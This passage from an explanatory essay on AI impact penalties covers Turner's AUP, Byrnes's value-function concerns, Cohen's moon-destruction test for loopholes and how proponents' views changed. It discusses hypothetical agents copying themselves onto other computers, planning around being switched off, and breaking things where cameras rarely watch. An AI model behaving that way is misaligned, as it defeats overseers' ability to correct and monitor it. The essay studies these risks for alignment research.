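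An impact penalty is therefore a training signal and not a constraint. Suppose the engineer trains the milk robot in houses where the only breakable things stand on the floor. The penalty could teach it to keep its impact low, or only to steer round objects on the floor. Both habits earn the same total in training, so no choice of λ favours one over the other. In a house with a toddler and an electronic lock, a robot that only steers round objects has no reason to leave the lock alone. But it isn't looking for loopholes in the impact measure either. If Turner is right, the penalty loses its guarantee, but the objection about clever low-scoring plans is weaker too.

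Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a different kind of system. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses agents that plan ahead and learn mostly from their own experience. Such an agent judges a plan with a *value function*, a learned estimate of future reward that is good for familiar plans but may be badly wrong for new ones. Byrnes compares this with a person who has never tried an addictive drug and avoids it because of values learned elsewhere, even though the drug would strongly activate the brain's reward system.

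The actual reward corrects the value function's estimate only after the agent has acted. If the milk robot underestimates the penalty for breaking a vase, breaking one corrects the estimate. The same mistake about copying itself onto other computers would be corrected too late, because the copies would already exist. Engineers usually deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until the agent is capable enough to foresee the interruption and plan around it.

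More training would bring the value function closer to the reward, but Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that the better an agent's desires fit the reward, the more it exploits the reward's mistakes. For example, if the impact penalty relies on cameras, then at λ = 1 the robot loses 4 points for breaking the vase only if a camera sees it, and the short route saves 0.4. Wherever the cameras would catch fewer than one breakage in ten, training teaches the robot to break the vase. Stopping the updates early avoids this, but the agent then has to extend half-formed desires to situations it has never met. Byrnes offers no general solution.

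An engineer can avoid the delay by calculating the penalty for every plan before the robot acts, as the versions of AUP with a perfect model did in the grid worlds. The robot then weighs its impact against the reward for fetching milk. But it is again searching for the plan with the highest total, so its safety depends on the impact measure having no serious loopholes.

### Cohen's test

Trying an untested impact measure on a powerful agent could be fatal if it fails. Michael Cohen proposed a way to make a flawed measure fail early and harmlessly. The agent maximises only the reward from its next *k* steps. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but blowing up the moon earns a much larger reward, *R*. The agent gets no reward unless its measured impact is below 1.

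If the measure works, the agent can't gain by trying to blow up the moon. If the measure has a loophole, the agent will try as soon as it has a plan whose chance of success exceeds 1/*R*, because its expected reward is then higher than it could get by behaving. If *R* is a million, a chance of just over one in a million is enough. People would almost certainly see the attempt fail and would know that the measure was broken. The short horizon matters because an agent that cared about the distant future might wait for a better plan.

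Cohen's main assumption is that the agent's chances don't jump from one in a million to 90% in a single step. He thought such a jump unlikely, and suggested restricting what the agent can observe so that it learns only a little at a time.

An agent that never tries to damage the moon passes the test, but this may be because it can't think of a way to do so, not because the measure is sound. Running the same agent without the penalty would help to tell these apart, since an agent that the penalty had been restraining should then make at least a feeble attempt. The agent may also have learned not to care about the prize, which is plausible if Turner is right about training. Even a convincing pass covers only one prize, *k* steps and one level of ability. A more capable agent might find a loophole that this one missed, so engineers would have to repeat the test as the system improved.

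### How the proponents' views have changed

In 2020 Turner estimated a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks in systems less capable than people. He gave only a 25% chance that there is a simple formula that would prevent catastrophe.

In 2021 Turner told the podcast AXRP that he was no longer very excited about using impact penalties to control highly capable AI. He cited competition between companies, and said that a penalty doesn't address whether a trained system adopts the goal its designers wrote. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he went further and called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", where AGI means AI with general, human-level abilities. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier, although he still thought it remarkable that preserving its ability to achieve one random goal could make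 an agent cautious. A fellow researcher, who had also left the topic, replied that impact measures had mainly helped to clear up confusion.

*Low impact agency*, however, concluded in 2023 that the approach was promising at least in the medium term, provided researchers dealt with changes in the AI's model of the world.

In October 2024 Turner wrote that AI had developed differently than he had expected when he worked on AUP. He found it hard to imagine a robot built on a language model that understood its owner wanted a clean room and still broke vases to finish sooner, and he thought such a robot was more likely to break them by accident. Experiments by Chang and colleagues in 2026 make this look too optimistic, because the models they tested often recognised a danger when asked about it and then caused the harm anyway. Turner also had doubts about his theorems on power, because they treat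 reward as the agent's goal, and he sometimes thought of retracting the best-known paper.

He still thought AUP might be useful for making language-model agents check with their users before taking a step with large effects. But he added that asking the agents to do so might be enough.
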